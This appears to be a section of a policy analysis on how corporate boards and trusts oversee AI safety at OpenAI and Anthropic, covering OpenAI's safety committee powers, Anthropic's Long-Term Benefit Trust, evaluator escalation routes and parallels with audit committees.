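OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's position firmer in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Their main conditions were:

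- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees safety in both the development and the release of models.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the business, but can attend that board's meetings and receive the safety information its members get.
- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
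- The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.

These are unusually strong powers for a board committee. Control over development matters because a committee that could only block releases would have had no authority over the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's committee could have required changes to the tests, but only if someone had told it about the early warnings staff saw in May and June.

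The conditions made the Foundation only partly independent of the business. They required only two of its directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the board of the business after the first year. The other directors can serve on both boards, and would then be supervising themselves. Because the Foundation is a nonprofit, the committee's members also have no shareholders to answer to, so holding them to their duties falls mainly to the attorneys general. One of them, California's Rob Bonta, has since named the Foundation as a defendant in his lawsuit over the break-in.

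In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who has experience of outside evaluation, joined the committee. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, and later worked on AI safety for the American government's institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable.

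Christiano can judge technical evidence without relying on a manager, and he already agreed with much of what outside critics say when he joined the board. But he is only one director, and he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

There is little such evidence about the committee itself. A user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that the committee has the final say on releases, including the release of Astra a week earlier. It also said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever held back a model, so outsiders can't tell whether it has privately prevented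 dangerous releases or approved everything.

The committee's information also depends on how managers organise the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. If managers did split up such a team, directors could still have the power to halt a release but less evidence for deciding when to use it.

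### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders indirect influence through a trust that can elect most of the company's seven-person board. The trust holds this right through a special class of stock with no economic value. Trustees also advise managers on major decisions, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but calls the trust opaque.

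A reviewer with a serious finding could ask the trustees to press the board or to commission an outside review. If the directors ignored the trustees, the trustees could in time elect new directors. That would be too slow to stop a release planned for next week, but directors who want to keep their seats may listen sooner.

The trust can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but that does not always give it a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous description of the arrangement in early October, says that one of the four seats was vacant and that the chief executive breaks ties. Suppose the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a release and the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not. Amodei would have had the deciding vote. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have won by four votes to three.

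The trust's membership changed several times in 2026. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Stubbs has served on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, so he has experience of assessing technical claims from outside. The other two trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

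One seat is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper. Kahn describes the trustees as independent of management, but a trustee who might later want an executive job has a reason not to antagonise the executives. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and a similar rule for trustees would reduce this problem.

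Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, which protects them from investors who dislike their decisions. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was not public when loops described the structure, so outsiders could not check how large that majority must be.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing gives seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. Outside investors would find it as hard to force the founders to adopt a safety measure as to force the company to drop one, which leaves the trust as the main check on the founders.

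### Evaluators' route to OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements let evaluators bypass some of the managers who might filter a finding. Transluce takes disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its OpenAI contact first. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that fails, to the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

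The right to have the full report delivered is probably more useful than the right to complain. An evaluator may accept a refusal rather than complain and look difficult. The report goes to the committee whether or not there is a dispute, and OpenAI's managers can't shorten it to a reassuring sentence. It also puts any warning in writing, so the directors can't later claim that nobody told them.

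The committee will still see only what Transluce finds. OpenAI decides whether to grant the evaluators' requests for more access, and even a full report on a narrow set of records may miss the most important problem. Under the published terms, the committee doesn't have to reply or meet a deadline, and its decision doesn't have to be published.

Transluce's six-week assessment began in early December, so its findings can't reach the committee before the middle of January 2027. If Transluce reports that it could not answer its questions with the records it had, the committee could tell managers to provide more for the broader assessment due to follow. Outsiders could see whether managers did so if Transluce again published its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

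Apollo's argument with OpenAI about the scope of Apollo's own pilot also seems suited to the committee. Directors could compare the agreement with what managers had offered and settle the dispute in private, which might make it easier for both sides to compromise. It is not publicly known whether Apollo approached the committee before its head of research complained on social media. If evaluators get faster results by going public, they will have little reason to raise disputes privately.

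### The dismissed researchers' letter

Employees and former employees can also write to directors. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed did so in October. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety". They asked OpenAI to share the letter widely with its staff.

OpenAI defended the dismissals, but the committee is not known to have replied publicly. It may have questioned managers in private, or waited for legal advice because former employees might sue.

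The letter's complaint was a matter for directors. If staff are afraid to speak to evaluators, the committee loses information too, and it can't rely on managers to report that staff fear them. Directors could have hired an outside lawyer to interview staff in confidence and published the conclusions without naming anyone. They could have done this without first deciding whether the dismissals were fair.

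The directors may not have been neutral, however. Korbak and colleagues say they were rumoured to have shared a "board-level memo", and that nobody at OpenAI raised this with them before dismissing them. If a board document was part of the investigation, committee members had an interest in its outcome. This is another reason to use an outside investigator.

### Information and independence

Directors have better tools than any outside reviewer because they can see documents that evaluators can't publish, and they can act before a release without persuading a judge or a legislature. OpenAI's safety committee can overrule the company's thresholds, and the law gives directors a reason to take written warnings seriously. A rater or evaluator whose recommendations managers have refused for a year would do well to send the most serious ones to the board.

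These powers are of little use if directors hear only what managers tell them. Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards had full legal authority but, according to the lawsuits, did not learn enough to use it. Silicon Valley Bank's directors received bank supervisors' findings but often treated them as a compliance exercise, so better information alone may not be enough.

Investors can weaken directors even without a vote on safety. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A company that needs to keep raising money can't ignore its investors, whatever its charter allows. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)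 that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Weiss's doubts about whether mission-minded outsiders can stand up to founders and investors also apply here.

American rules on company accounts offer a partial remedy for the information problem. Since 2002, the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, has had to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor. The committee must also give employees a way to complain confidentially about accounting. New York Stock Exchange rules require it to meet the auditor without managers present.

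A developer could apply the same rules to safety without waiting for a law. Under them, OpenAI's safety committee would choose the evaluators, set their access and hear from them in private, and employees could write to it without going through their managers. The evaluators would still depend on the company for future work, but no longer on the executives whose decisions they assess. The White House accord of September 2026 partly follows this model by having board committees examine the auditors' results. However, the December timetable, which has each company hire its auditor by the end of the month, does not require the board to choose the auditor.
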